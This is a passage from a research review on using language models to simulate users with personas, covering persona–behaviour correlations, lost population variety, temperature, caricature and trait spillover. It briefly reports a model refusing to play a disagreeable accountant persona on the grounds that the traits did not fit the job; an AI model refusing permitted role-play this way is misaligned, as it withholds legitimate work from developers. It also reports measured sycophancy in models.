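Dana's personality comes from a prompt, but none of these models had been given one that way. In a further experiment closer to Dana's case, Han and colleagues told the 12 post-trained models to be, for example, "agreeable, supportive, compassionate", and repeated the questionnaires and the sycophancy task. They then calculated how well each result predicted whether the model had received the persona prompt.

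The study used logistic regression to estimate a coefficient $\beta$ for each score. When a score is one standard deviation higher, the odds that the persona prompt was present are $e^{\beta}$ times as high. For self-rated agreeableness, $\beta$ was 3.95, so the odds were about 52 times as high. For sycophancy, $\beta$ was 0.03, so the odds were 3% higher, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Similarly, models given a prompt describing strong self-regulation rated themselves as more self-regulated but took about as many risks in the card game as without it.

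Even a faithful simulation would show only a modest effect of agreeableness on sycophancy. Suppose the persona prompt makes a model two standard deviations more agreeable. If agreeableness and sycophancy correlate at 0.20, as a broad trait and a specific behaviour might in people, sycophancy should rise by 0.4 standard deviations, a $\beta$ of roughly 0.4. Han and colleagues tried three styles of persona prompt, and their estimates ranged from −0.05, which is effectively zero, to 0.32, which is fairly close to the effect expected in people. All three styles raised self-rated agreeableness by similar amounts, so a developer who checked only the questionnaire could not tell them apart.

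Several of the same researchers then tested whether narrower questions would predict behaviour better. Kocielnik and colleagues used the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts whether people will do a specific act from their intentions, attitudes and sense of social pressure about it. A Big Five item might measure whether someone is cautious in general, whereas an intention item measures whether they intend to flip cards carefully in this card game. In people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

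The team gave 11 models both kinds of questionnaire and four tasks much like the earlier ones. They ran each combination twice, once with the questionnaire and task in the same conversation and once with them in separate conversations. The table shows the correlations for the behaviour-specific questions, using attitudes for honesty and intentions for the rest. In the last column, the models also had personas.

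| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Risk-taking with cards | 0.22 | 0.12 | no clear change |
| Avoiding stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

Excluding stereotypes, the average within one conversation was 0.40, close to the human figure. The Big Five predicted almost nothing under the same conditions. Even the most predictive trait for each of the other three tasks reached only 0.06 or 0.07. On stereotypes, models with a stronger stated intention to be unbiased consistently made more stereotyped associations.

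The 0.40 overstates the link between questionnaire answers and behaviour, because the questionnaire itself influenced the behaviour. Half the time it asked about one policy, such as judging independently, and half the time about the opposite, such as deferring when uncertain. Models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just read about. When the task moved to a new conversation, they still gave similar answers to the sycophancy questionnaire, but their sycophantic behaviour was unrelated to their earlier behaviour. Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link between answers and behaviour overall. Qwen3 235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

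A developer testing a persona before using it might give Dana a questionnaire and then start the parcel conversation in the same thread. The questionnaire may act as an extra instruction, in which case a successful test is weak evidence of how Dana will behave in later conversations without the questionnaire.

Kocielnik and colleagues gave the models 30 character descriptions from PersonaHub, which might have restored the link by providing a stable identity in both conversations. Self-reports became more consistent between conversations in three-quarters of the model-task combinations, but no model that had lost the link regained it. This is a weak test because PersonaHub's descriptions say little about temperament, although the team chose characters with varied personalities.

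Narrow descriptions also seem to work better in the prompt. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) tests how closely personas built from economic traits and personas built from the Big Five can match individual people's choices in games. Four economic traits fitted slightly better than all five personality traits. Some of the improvement came from having more personas to choose from, because even irrelevant placebo traits helped.

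### Personas that act in character

In other experiments, assigned traits do change a model's behaviour. *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) varied the strength of a trait continuously and had the model play the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to share. Sharing rose most with honesty and humility, less with agreeableness, and not at all with emotionality, the same order as in studies of people. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* summarises 2026 work by Sakai and colleagues, who found that agreeable personas made three GPT models, including GPT-5, more cooperative in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

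Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Tencent, report the highest figures. They tested simulated users for whom no real personality scores exist, so they used each persona's self-report on six BFI-2 facets, including assertiveness, respectfulness and emotional volatility, as the standard. They correlated the self-report with the persona's choices in 30 everyday situations, where every option has a fixed score from 1 to 5, and with its free answers to 18 questions about what it has done, which another language model scored.

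The team built 75 personas from fictional characters and public figures, and another 200 that were each based on a single conversation between an anonymous person and a chatbot. Correlations between the personas' self-reported personality and their behaviour, averaged over the two kinds of behaviour, ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. For the 75 characters and public figures, the correlations were highest when the prompt stated the traits outright and lowest when it contained only dialogue.

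Zhang and colleagues found that personas' behaviour fitted their own self-reports better than other personas' self-reports. This comparison matters because self-reports and behaviour could correlate highly even if the personas were all alike. If every simulated user rated itself as curious and calm, and then behaved that way, each would match everyone else's questionnaire as well as its own. Correlations across personas, calculated one facet at a time, were also high. For the 75 known characters, they averaged 0.80 for scenario choices and 0.71 for free answers.

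The personas' behaviour agreed less with outside opinion. Visitors to a website called the Personality Database vote on the personalities of the same characters, and these votes correlated with scenario choices at 0.57 and with free answers at 0.52. Some of the drop is probably measurement error, because the votes are crude and cover only the five broad traits. But a persona can also match its own self-report and still misrepresent the character. When the prompt contained only dialogue, behaviour correlated with the self-report at 0.65 to 0.78, depending on the model, but with the votes at only 0.47 to 0.55. Zhang and colleagues therefore present their method as a way to compare persona prompts, and don't claim that a high score means a simulated user is realistic.

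A model that follows a simulated user's stated trait can also let that trait affect unrelated choices. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed only a simulated user's appetite for risk, then offered choices that had nothing to do with risk, such as a bright or a muted phone case. The five open models tested took the risk description into account where it was relevant, but it also changed their choice of colour. Even when the prompt said the user had no colour preference, the probabilities of the choices shifted by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of the test settings, depending on the model. When the prompt named a preferred kind of colour, shifts that large occurred in at most 3.6% of settings. The models could correctly report that the user had no preference and still choose as if the user had one.

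### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whose personality the researchers measured. Contreras compared models with one another, and Han and colleagues' main analysis used the small differences between runs of models without personas. The Tencent experiments used widely differing personas and kept the persona prompt in place during both the questionnaire and the behaviour. Strong agreement between the two is unsurprising because the same description shaped both.

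That can't be the whole explanation, because persona prompts were also present in both parts of Han and colleagues' agreeableness experiment, and sycophancy hardly changed. The kind of behaviour being tested also matters. A Tencent scenario describes an everyday situation and offers options written to show more or less of a single facet. A model that recognises respect can pick the respectful option, much as it can match an adjective to a questionnaire item. In the card game, the model picks a number from 0 to 32 and has to work out for itself what a self-disciplined person would choose. In the sycophancy task, an agreeable character has a reason to give in, but the model is also told to give the most ethical answer.

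Using one model to produce the self-report and both kinds of behaviour pushes the Tencent figures up further, because the model's tendencies affect all three. A language model then scores the free answers, and such scores can differ from human ratings. In Contreras's results, the models' self-rated responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by a panel of LLM judges, but at only 0.18 with human ratings. Zhang and colleagues obtained similar scores from three different judge models, but that would not reveal a bias that all the judges share.

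When Dana writes training data, she is most like the Tencent personas, because her description stays in the prompt throughout, it states her traits openly, and her output is free text. Contreras's near-zero correlation therefore tells us little about her, since it describes how models differ when they have no character to play. But Dana has to decide over several turns whether to accept an apology, push for compensation or give up. Those decisions are more like the tasks than like questions designed to bring out her respectfulness.

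*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated 2,000 conversations with GPT-4o playing both sides, giving the simulated person high or low extraversion and agreeableness. In some conversations, a job candidate negotiated salary and starting date with an AI hiring manager. In others, the AI had a motive to hide information, such as selling a more expensive product. The researchers then ran the same scenarios with 290 real people.

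In the simulated hiring negotiations, personality mattered more than anything the researchers changed about the AI. Extraverted candidates were warmer, while agreeable ones showed more empathy and won worse terms. Among the real participants, personality had weaker effects, and whether the AI revealed some of its reasoning mattered most. Agreeableness made little difference, but only 25 of the 290 people scored on the low side of the scale, so the experiment could hardly have detected what disagreeable people do differently. The simulation also compared candidates who were clearly high or clearly low in a trait, whereas most people fall somewhere between.

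Simulations in other fields also show effects that are absent in people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. So a persona prompt that openly describes a trait can give that trait more influence over a conversation than it would have in real life.

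The evidence best supports trusting Dana's tone, because her blunt, worried messages are similar to the open-ended answers in which personas stay in character. There is less reason to trust when she gives in, or the 1-to-5 rating she gives the assistant afterwards. Those are choices, and a persona prompt may leave a choice unchanged, exaggerate the trait's effect on it, or change it for reasons unrelated to the trait.

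## How much of the variety among people is lost?

A training set may need thousands of simulated customers, who should differ from one another roughly as much as real customers do and in similar ways. They can fail to do this as a group even if each one is believable.

Suppose half of the parcel company's customers are polite and half rude, half are calm and half anxious, and all four combinations are common. Simulated customers can fail to reproduce this variety in three ways. Their answers to a single question may span a narrower range, so that nobody is more than slightly rude. They may match the split on each question but lack some combinations. For example, if every polite customer is calm and every rude one anxious, the assistant never talks to a polite, anxious customer. Or they may vary a great deal but still leave some real people without a simulated counterpart. A simulated population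 can avoid one of these failures and still have another.

### Narrower answers to a single question

One way to measure spread is to count how many answer options a population effectively uses. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, calculate this from the share of the population $p_c$ that chooses each option $c$:

$$E=\frac{1}{\sum_c p_c^2}$$

On a five-point scale, $E$ is 5 if all options are equally popular and 1 if everyone gives the same answer. If 84% choose "3", 8% choose "1" and 8% choose "5", the squared shares are 0.7056, 0.0064 and 0.0064. They add up to 0.7184, so $E$ is 1/0.7184, or about 1.4. Although people use three options, their answers vary only a little more than if everyone agreed.

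Those shares resemble the answers of CoSER-Llama-8B, a model fine-tuned on literary characters for role-play. It answered "3" to 83.7% of questions on the 44-item BFI and never used "2" or "4". Its $E$ averaged 1.36 per item, compared with 3.69 for people. Six of the other seven models that Xiao and colleagues tested also fell below the human figure, with averages from 2.35 to 3.58.

Commercial models' answers to attitude surveys also vary less than people's. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini the attributes of 14,000 real respondents from 28 countries and compared the models' answers to 15 questions with the respondents' own. The most popular option accounted for about 46% of the simulated answers and 30% of the human ones. One in five people said they were "not at all interested" in politics, compared with only one in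 a thousand simulated people.

Gemini's answers varied more than people's on six of the 15 questions, including all three about trusting others. But both models consistently produced too little variation among people with the same description. The 31 attributes in the persona prompt predicted 19% of the variation in human answers, but about 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. The variation they didn't predict was about a third of the human amount for Gemini and less than a fifth for GPT-5-mini. In the human answers, some of this unpredicted variation is carelessness and measurement error, but much of it comes from experiences and opinions that no short description includes. Two simulated caretakers who both fitted Dana's description would react to a late parcel much more similarly than two real ones would.

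Studies that check how much simulated people vary usually find that they vary less than real people. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 simulation studies. Only nine checked variation, and seven of those found less of it than in real people.

### Measuring a whole population

Xiao and colleagues looked beyond single questions by treating each respondent's 44 BFI answers as one point in a 44-dimensional space, where similar sets of answers lie close together. They compared 2,058 Americans with 1,144 personas played by eight models. Each persona prompt listed 26 attributes, including age, job, politics, hobbies and a low, neutral or high level of each Big Five trait. They used three measures to describe how the simulated points are arranged.

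Coverage is the share of real people who have a simulated user nearby. "Nearby" depends on how crowded that part of the human population is. For each real person $h_j$, the radius $r_k(h_j)$ is the distance to their $k$-th nearest human neighbour. With $N_h$ people and simulated users $g_i$,

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{j=1}^{N_h}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\min_i\lVert h_j-g_i\rVert\le r_k(h_j)\right]$$

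The bracket counts as 1 if the closest simulated user falls within the radius, and 0 otherwise.

Uniformity shows whether the simulated users spread out or form clumps. It uses the Hopkins statistic, which ecologists developed to study how plants are distributed. Let $u_t$ be the distance from a random location to the nearest simulated user, and $w_t$ the distance from a randomly chosen simulated user to its nearest neighbour:

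$$H=\frac{\sum_t u_t}{\sum_t u_t+\sum_t w_t}$$

$H$ is about 0.5 when points are scattered at random. If random locations are on average 9 units from the nearest user, but users are on average 1 unit from the nearest other user, $H$ is 0.9, which suggests tight clusters with empty space between them. Values near 0 mean the points are evenly spaced, as on a grid.

Complexity estimates in how many independent ways the users differ. If $r_\ell$ is the distance from a user to its $\ell$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate around that user is

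$$\text{LID}=-\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{r_\ell}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is higher when users differ in more ways. Users who differ in only one way lie along a line, so each further neighbour is noticeably more distant than the last. If they differ in many ways, the nearest neighbours are all about equally far away. For example, three neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4 give an LID of about 1, while distances of 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 13.

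The last two columns of the table show how closely each model followed the assigned traits. One gives the rank correlation between the assigned level and the questionnaire score, and the other gives Cohen's *d* between personas assigned a high level and those assigned a low level, averaged over the five traits.

| | Effective options | Coverage | Uniformity (*H*) | Complexity (LID) | Match with assigned trait | High–low gap (*d*) |
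|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.69 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.36 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.98 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 3.02 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.23 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 1.36 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 2.35 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
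| HER-32B | 3.58 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 4.49 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

Seven of the eight models produced populations that were more clustered than the human one and about a third to a half as complex. Xiao and colleagues call this persona collapse, meaning that many different personas produce the same few patterns of answers. Qwen3 4B produced users who resembled 80% of real people, but those users differed from one another in only about half as many ways as people do.

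MiniMax-M2-Her's simulated users came near only 6% of real people and barely followed their assigned traits. The model would still look best on variety alone, because its users were more complex than people and evenly spread. Random answering also raises complexity, because unrelated errors on 44 questions add 44 ways to differ. Careless human respondents have the same effect, so part of the human complexity score of 14.4 is probably noise as well.

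### Following the persona too closely

The models that followed their personas best also exaggerated the differences between them. In every model with a match above 0.9, the high and low groups were more than six standard deviations apart, and in Qwen3 32B they were 13.7 apart. Personality researchers describe a difference of 2 as "huge", and typical differences between groups of people on the Big Five are 0.1 to 0.5. A model can score well on fidelity by putting all the "high" personas at one end of the scale and all the "low" ones at the other, because this ranks every "high" persona above every "low" one, but it leaves no personas in the middle.

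The human benchmark is somewhat unfair because the typical differences are between groups such as men and women, who overlap a great deal, whereas Xiao and colleagues sorted personas by the trait itself. If people's scores follow a bell curve, comparing the top third with the bottom third gives a *d* of about 4, because scores vary little within each third. Gaps of 7.7 to 13.7 are still far larger.

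Training for role-play reduced coverage in both cases that Xiao and colleagues examined. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on literary characters, which produced CoSER-Llama-8B, cut coverage from 0.47 to 0.16. Fine-tuning Qwen3 32B on characters cut it from 0.64 to 0.56, and HER-32B, which also had reinforcement learning, reached only 0.38. Reinforcement learning raised complexity from 4.6 to 6.8, so the simulated users became more varied, but they did not become more like people.

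Adding more personas did not help either. As Xiao and colleagues increased the sample from 50 to 1,100 personas, the models gained little coverage or complexity and became more clustered. They conclude that even a collection as large as PersonaHub, which has a billion personas, would not solve the problem, although they tested no more than 1,100.

Some of the measured collapse may come from the design of the personas. Xiao and colleagues combined attributes at random and removed contradictory profiles, such as a five-year-old accountant, so the personas don't correspond to the 2,058 Americans. People vary continuously on each trait, but the prompts allowed only three levels, so even a model that followed its instructions perfectly might produce clusters. Nemotron-Personas has a milder form of this problem because it uses five labels per trait. Most of the models were also small and open,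 with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and none was a general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

The results also depend on the task. When the same personas judged 131 moral dilemmas, CoSER-Llama-8B used more of the scale than any other model (4.27 effective options), while Qwen3 4B used only 1.20 and gave the same answer for every persona on 17 of them. When the personas introduced themselves in free text, they stated their gender 89% of the time and their country 86%, but their social class only 23%. If a developer varies class in the prompts, it may rarely show up in the conversations.

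### Missing combinations and missing people

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, avoid the mismatch between invented personas and real respondents. They took 100 questions from each of two American surveys, one on values and one on politics, and had models answer as people with the same demographic attributes as groups of real respondents. For each real person, they found the most similar simulated one. Their respondent coverage gap is

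$$\text{RCG}=\frac{d^{95}_{H\to G}}{d^{95}_{H\to H}}$$

The numerator is the 95th-percentile distance from a real person to their nearest simulated counterpart. The denominator is the same percentile of the distance to the nearest other real person. A fresh sample of real people scores 1.00, and higher values mean that the hardest people to match have no close simulated counterpart.

Six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.37, where lower is better. A program that drew each answer from the human answer shares, ignoring links between questions, did better, with 1.16 on the values survey and 1.25 on the politics survey. A statistical model that also used correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04 and 1.09. Both had the advantage of seeing the human answers. But even when Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the language models' answer shares question by question, their scores only fell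 to between 1.13 and 1.23. Wrong shares on single questions therefore explain only part of the failure, and much of the rest comes from wrong combinations of answers.

The models failed in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B's simulated people stayed close to typical respondents and missed unusual ones. On the politics survey, GPT-5.4 nano and two other models instead produced people unlike any real respondent. Two larger models that are no longer current, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly better than independent draws on politics but never as well as the statistical model. Even with 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, three small open models remained above 1, while independent draws reached 1.00.

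These surveys concern values and politics, so the exact figures may not apply to personality. A combination of traits can disappear from the simulated users altogether if the model refuses to play it. Xiao and colleagues recorded HER-32B refusing to play an accountant with high neuroticism and low agreeableness, partly on the grounds that those traits were a poor fit for a stable accounting career.

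### Where simulation fails most

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers, covering surveys, economic choices, moral dilemmas and personality questionnaires. The benchmark asks how a group of people would divide over the options. Its score compares the model's prediction $Q$ with the human shares $P$ and an even split $U$:

$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

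TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. If people split 70/30, an even split is off by 0.20. A prediction of 62/38 is off by 0.08 and scores 60. A prediction of 90/10 names the right majority but is also off by 0.20, so it scores zero. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average for the dataset, so that questions on which people split evenly don't cause a division by zero.)

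The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 overall. The five strongest models scored 26 to 51 on a Big Five questionnaire, but all scored below zero on a Machiavellianism questionnaire, meaning that guessing an even split would have been more accurate. They also did worse than an even split on ratings of jokes and on one of two sets of moral dilemmas. Hu and colleagues suspect that safety training makes socially undesirable attitudes harder to simulate. This could be a problem for red-teamers, who might want to simulate manipulative users. All of these models are several generations old, and scores rose with model size, so newer models may do better.

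Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On questions where people mostly agreed, instruction tuning improved the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people became more divided. It reached zero at a normalised entropy of about 0.8 (0 means everyone agrees and 1 means an even split), which is a split of about 76 to 24 on a question with two options. On the most divisive questions, the base models did better.

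The comparison is imperfect because Hu and colleagues read the base models' predictions from their token probabilities but asked the instruction-tuned models to state percentages. Stating accurate percentages is also easier than simulating people who vary that much. A model might correctly state that 30% of customers would complain and still have every simulated customer accept the apology.

### Why the variety disappears

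The best-supported explanation for this loss of variety is training towards a single preferred answer. In pretraining, a model does best when its predictions match how often each continuation occurs. If 40% of people would write one thing and 60% another, the ideal prediction is 40/60. Post-training instead rewards responses, which does little to preserve the less popular one. In this example, a model that reproduced the human split would match a randomly chosen person 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while one that always gave the majority answer would match 60%.

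The choice of training reward contributes to the loss of variety, at least in one small model on one survey. In *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3 4B to predict survey answers, changing only the reward. The first was rewarded for exact matches. The second was also rewarded for choosing options that it had been underusing compared with people in the same demographic group. The mismatch between simulated and human distributions was 34.5% lower in the second version than in the first, or 14.6% lower on unseen questions, with about the same accuracy.

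In *SimBench*, Hu and colleagues estimate that instruction tuning directly raised the score by 6.46 points, probably because the models followed instructions better, and lowered it by 1.74 points by making their answers less varied. Going back to base models would therefore lower the score overall, and the best base model scored only 15.9.

Wu and colleagues place the cause earlier, in pretraining, which they argue favours common expressions and produces an "average persona". This is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic above, since a model that ignored rare expressions would predict text less well. But a model may learn little about people who rarely appear in its training text. Xiao and colleagues tested no base models, so we can't tell from their results how much of the collapse existed before post-training.

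Models also rely heavily on whichever part of a persona is closest in meaning to the question. When Suchecki and Florès asked about personal responsibility for climate change, the persona's rating of "caring for nature" accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers. Among real people it accounted for 25%, less than their country did. If a model relies on one line of the persona and largely ignores the other 30, all the simulated people who share that line give much the same answer.

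### Why temperature adds noise

Developers often try to restore variety by raising the sampling temperature, which makes less likely words more probable. At temperature $T$, a model chooses option $i$ with probability proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$, where $p_i$ is its probability at a temperature of 1. If Dana accepts an apology with probability 0.90, argues with probability 0.08 and leaves with probability 0.02 at a temperature of 1, these probabilities become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10 at a temperature of 2.

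Raising the temperature makes more Danas argue, but nothing about them explains why. A real customer who argues once is more likely to argue again and to rate the assistant poorly, because all three come from the same temperament. Temperature changes each choice separately, so Dana may leave one conversation angry and be calm in the next. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) describes variation between runs of a model as noise around one fixed judgement, and variation between people as real differences in interpretation.

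Experiments support this. Suchecki and Florès gave GPT-5-mini the same questions three times for each of 1,000 personas, at its fixed default temperature. The variation between runs was only 12% of the variation in people's answers that the personas did not explain. Kumagae and Kaneko tested temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. Raising the temperature barely changed how many real people the models covered, but it produced more simulated people who resembled no real person. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), raising the temperature above the default moved the correlations between questionnaires further from the human ones in all three models tested.

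Raising the temperature doesn't always make answers more varied. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked six models how strongly people from the United States, Mexico and Chile would express emotions such as pride and guilt, on a six-point scale. By a similar measure of how many options were effectively in use, people used about five and the models about three. They also raised each model's temperature as high as it could go while remaining coherent, which significantly increased variety in only two models, Qwen3 32B and DeepSeek R1. At the higher temperature, Qwen's answers matched the human cultural patterns less well.

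Better prompts may not solve the problem either. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires as Lithuanian employees. A real employee's answers within one questionnaire had a standard deviation of 1.19, compared with 0.79 for a simulated employee's. The simulated employees differed from the real ones in other ways too, and neither an instruction to correct for bias nor examples of real people's answers closed the overall gap.

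A developer can distinguish noise from real variety by running each persona several times. Xiao and colleagues generated three self-introductions per persona. In MiniMax-M2-Her, only 17% of the variation in writing style came from differences between personas, and the rest came from differences between runs of the same persona. Qwen3 4B reached 51%, but nearly one in seven of its introductions opened with the same template. If runs of the same persona differ as much as runs of different personas, adding more personas will mostly add more noise.

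## When does a simulated personality become a caricature?

A developer whose simulated customers all sound alike may try stronger persona prompts. Calling Dana "furious" instead of "blunt" will make her stand out from the other customers, but it may also make her unlike any real one. She may express so much anger that she barely mentions her parcel, or the model may give her tastes and opinions unrelated to anger.

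### How CoMPosT measures caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) adapts a definition of caricature from 1975. A caricature individuates its subject, meaning that people can tell whom it depicts, and it exaggerates the features that make the subject recognisable. A cartoonist who doubles the size of a politician's large nose has drawn a caricature if people can still recognise the politician. By this definition, a persona may affect what a simulated user writes without making that user a caricature, since a customer described as blunt should complain more bluntly than the average customer.

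To apply the method to Dana, a developer would generate three sets of 100 messages: Dana writing about her parcel, "a customer" writing about the same parcel, and Dana writing with no topic given. To measure individuation, the developer would train a classifier on most of the first two sets and check whether it can tell apart the messages in the rest of those two sets with better than the 50% accuracy expected by chance.

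For exaggeration, she finds the words that distinguish Dana without a topic ("typical", "fed up") from an ordinary customer with a late parcel ("tracking", "depot"). A language model converts the sentences containing these words into vectors that represent their meaning. Subtracting the average vector for the parcel words from the average for Dana's words gives an axis that runs from the topic to the persona. If $c$ is the average cosine similarity between a set of messages and this axis, then

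$$\text{exaggeration}=\frac{c_{\text{Dana, parcel}}-c_{\text{customer, parcel}}}{c_{\text{Dana, no topic}}-c_{\text{customer, parcel}}}$$

A score of 0 means Dana writes about the parcel as any customer would, and a score of 1 means she writes as she would if given no topic. If the three similarities are 0.4 for Dana on the parcel, 0.1 for the ordinary customer and 0.5 for Dana without a topic, the score is (0.4 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0.1), or 0.75.

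Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write forum comments and answer interview questions as personas defined by race, gender, age or politics. A classifier could tell every persona from the default better than chance, so the exaggeration scores were more useful for comparing personas. In the forum comments, these scores were highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. The interviews produced a similar list, with an 80-year-old in place of the Black persona. The personas defined only as a man or a woman had the lowest scores.

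Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health, relationships and finance produced the most caricature, and specific topics produced much less. When asked to comment on computers and electronics, the model wrote about identity if it was simulating a nonbinary person, but about computers if it was simulating just a "person". Perhaps a broad topic gives the model so little to discuss that it writes about the persona instead. If so, Dana should be less of a caricature when the topic is a parcel that is nine days late and stuck in a depot than when it is shopping in general.

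The method compares a model's outputs only with other outputs from the same model. A high score shows that the persona displaces the topic, but without comments from real people, the method can't show how often people would mention their identity. It also misses some stereotypes. Cheng and colleagues found a "woman" persona praising a new vacuum cleaner, yet women's caricature scores were low. They didn't test personality traits, although the same calculation would work for traits.

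Later work suggests that demographic personas remain a problem. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five models and found that up to 10.5% of Hispanic personas' self-descriptions were not in English, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) varied the political parts of a persona to find which ones produce hyper-partisan simulated users.

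### Angry and distraught customers

Prompts for simulated customers often include an emotion. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that models exaggerate such instructions, an effect it calls directive amplification. When told that it was extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B wrote sobs and choked-back tears as stage directions. GPT-4o, given the same instruction, wrote "I'm really upset right now."

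Zhu and colleagues studied τ-bench, whose prompts mix facts about an order with instructions on how to behave, such as being upset and insisting on compensation. They had GPT-4o remove the behavioural instructions and keep the facts. Six models then played the customer with each version of the prompts, while GPT-4.1 always played the agent.

| Model playing the customer | Measure | With directions | Without |
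|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Acted-out gestures | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Acted-out gestures | 19.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4o | Acted-out gestures | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Words of frustration | 16.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o | Words of frustration | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | Average message length | 1,218 characters | 514 characters |

Some of the customers also put several neatly structured requests into one message. The directions can't be the only cause, because even without them, 43% of GPT-5's messages and 32% of GPT-5-mini's contained lists, compared with 0.2% of GPT-4o's.

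Removing the directions raised the agent's average success rate on retail tasks from 61.4% to 68.4%, but made almost no difference on airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the directions add artificial difficulty. But overacting doesn't fully explain the result. The largest gain, 16.7 percentage points, came with GPT-4o, whose customers hardly overacted. Telling a customer to insist on compensation makes the agent's job harder however the customer phrases it, and some real customers do insist. The gains with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were under two points, too small to mean much when repeating an identical airline test could change the result by eight points.

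An instruction like "be angry" doesn't show how strongly real people express anger, so the intensity depends on the model. Zhu and colleagues found that instructions alone could produce caricatures, and that pairing each one with real users' messages helped keep the intensity realistic.

### Traits that spill over

A persona prompt can also change behaviour that it doesn't mention. Ren and colleagues investigated why a simulated user's appetite for risk affected its choice of phone case.

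The question is a choice between two cases with the same price, fit and grip, one vivid tangerine and the other muted pewter. The prompt describes a user who prefers either variable or stable outcomes when the expected value is equal, and only that description changes. A separate question, about taking on a sales region with variable or stable sales, checks that the model follows the risk description. Without this check, a model that ignored the persona would appear to have no spillover into color choice.

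Ren and colleagues tested three versions of the prompt: one that didn't mention colour, one that gave the user a colour preference, and one that said the user had no consistent leaning. They measured how much the probability of choosing the tangerine case changed when the prompt described the user as risk-seeking instead of cautious. To pass, a model simulating a user without a preference didn't have to pick each case half the time. It could pick pewter every time, because the risk description would then have no effect on its choice.

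When the prompt doesn't mention colour, a shift in the simulated user's colour choice isn't necessarily a mistake, because risk-takers may really like brighter things. But saying that the user has no colour preference should prevent the shift. In 477 invented decisions, stating neutrality often failed to prevent shifts, whereas stating a preference nearly always worked. Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap. Where shifts were large both with colour left out and with neutrality stated, they went in the same direction in 1,237 of 1,240 cases, so the neutral sentence had not removed the association between risk and colour.

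Models may partly be matching a bold personality to a bold colour. When choosing between equally saturated reds and blues, two of the five models tested showed almost no spillover, but two others still shifted on more than four-fifths of the questions. Users' patience also affected their choice between horizontal and vertical layouts, where neither option is obviously bolder.

The neutrality results come from open models, most with 24 to 32 billion parameters. Ren and colleagues also tested eight models through commercial services, including GPT-5.5, but without the neutral sentence. In all eight, the simulated risk-seeking user chose the bolder design more often than the cautious user did, by 10 percentage points in Kimi K2.6 and 80 in Gemini 3 Flash.

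Spillover can distort an experiment even when the experimenter is measuring the right trait. Ren and colleagues estimated how much risk appetite affects investment by taking the share of risk-seeking users who chose the more volatile of two funds and subtracting the share of cautious users who did. They used 60 pairs of funds and told the models that the user had no colour preference and that the brochure colours were random. The estimated effect averaged 95.0 percentage points when the volatile fund had a vivid brochure and the stable fund a muted one, but 69.5 points when the colours were swapped.

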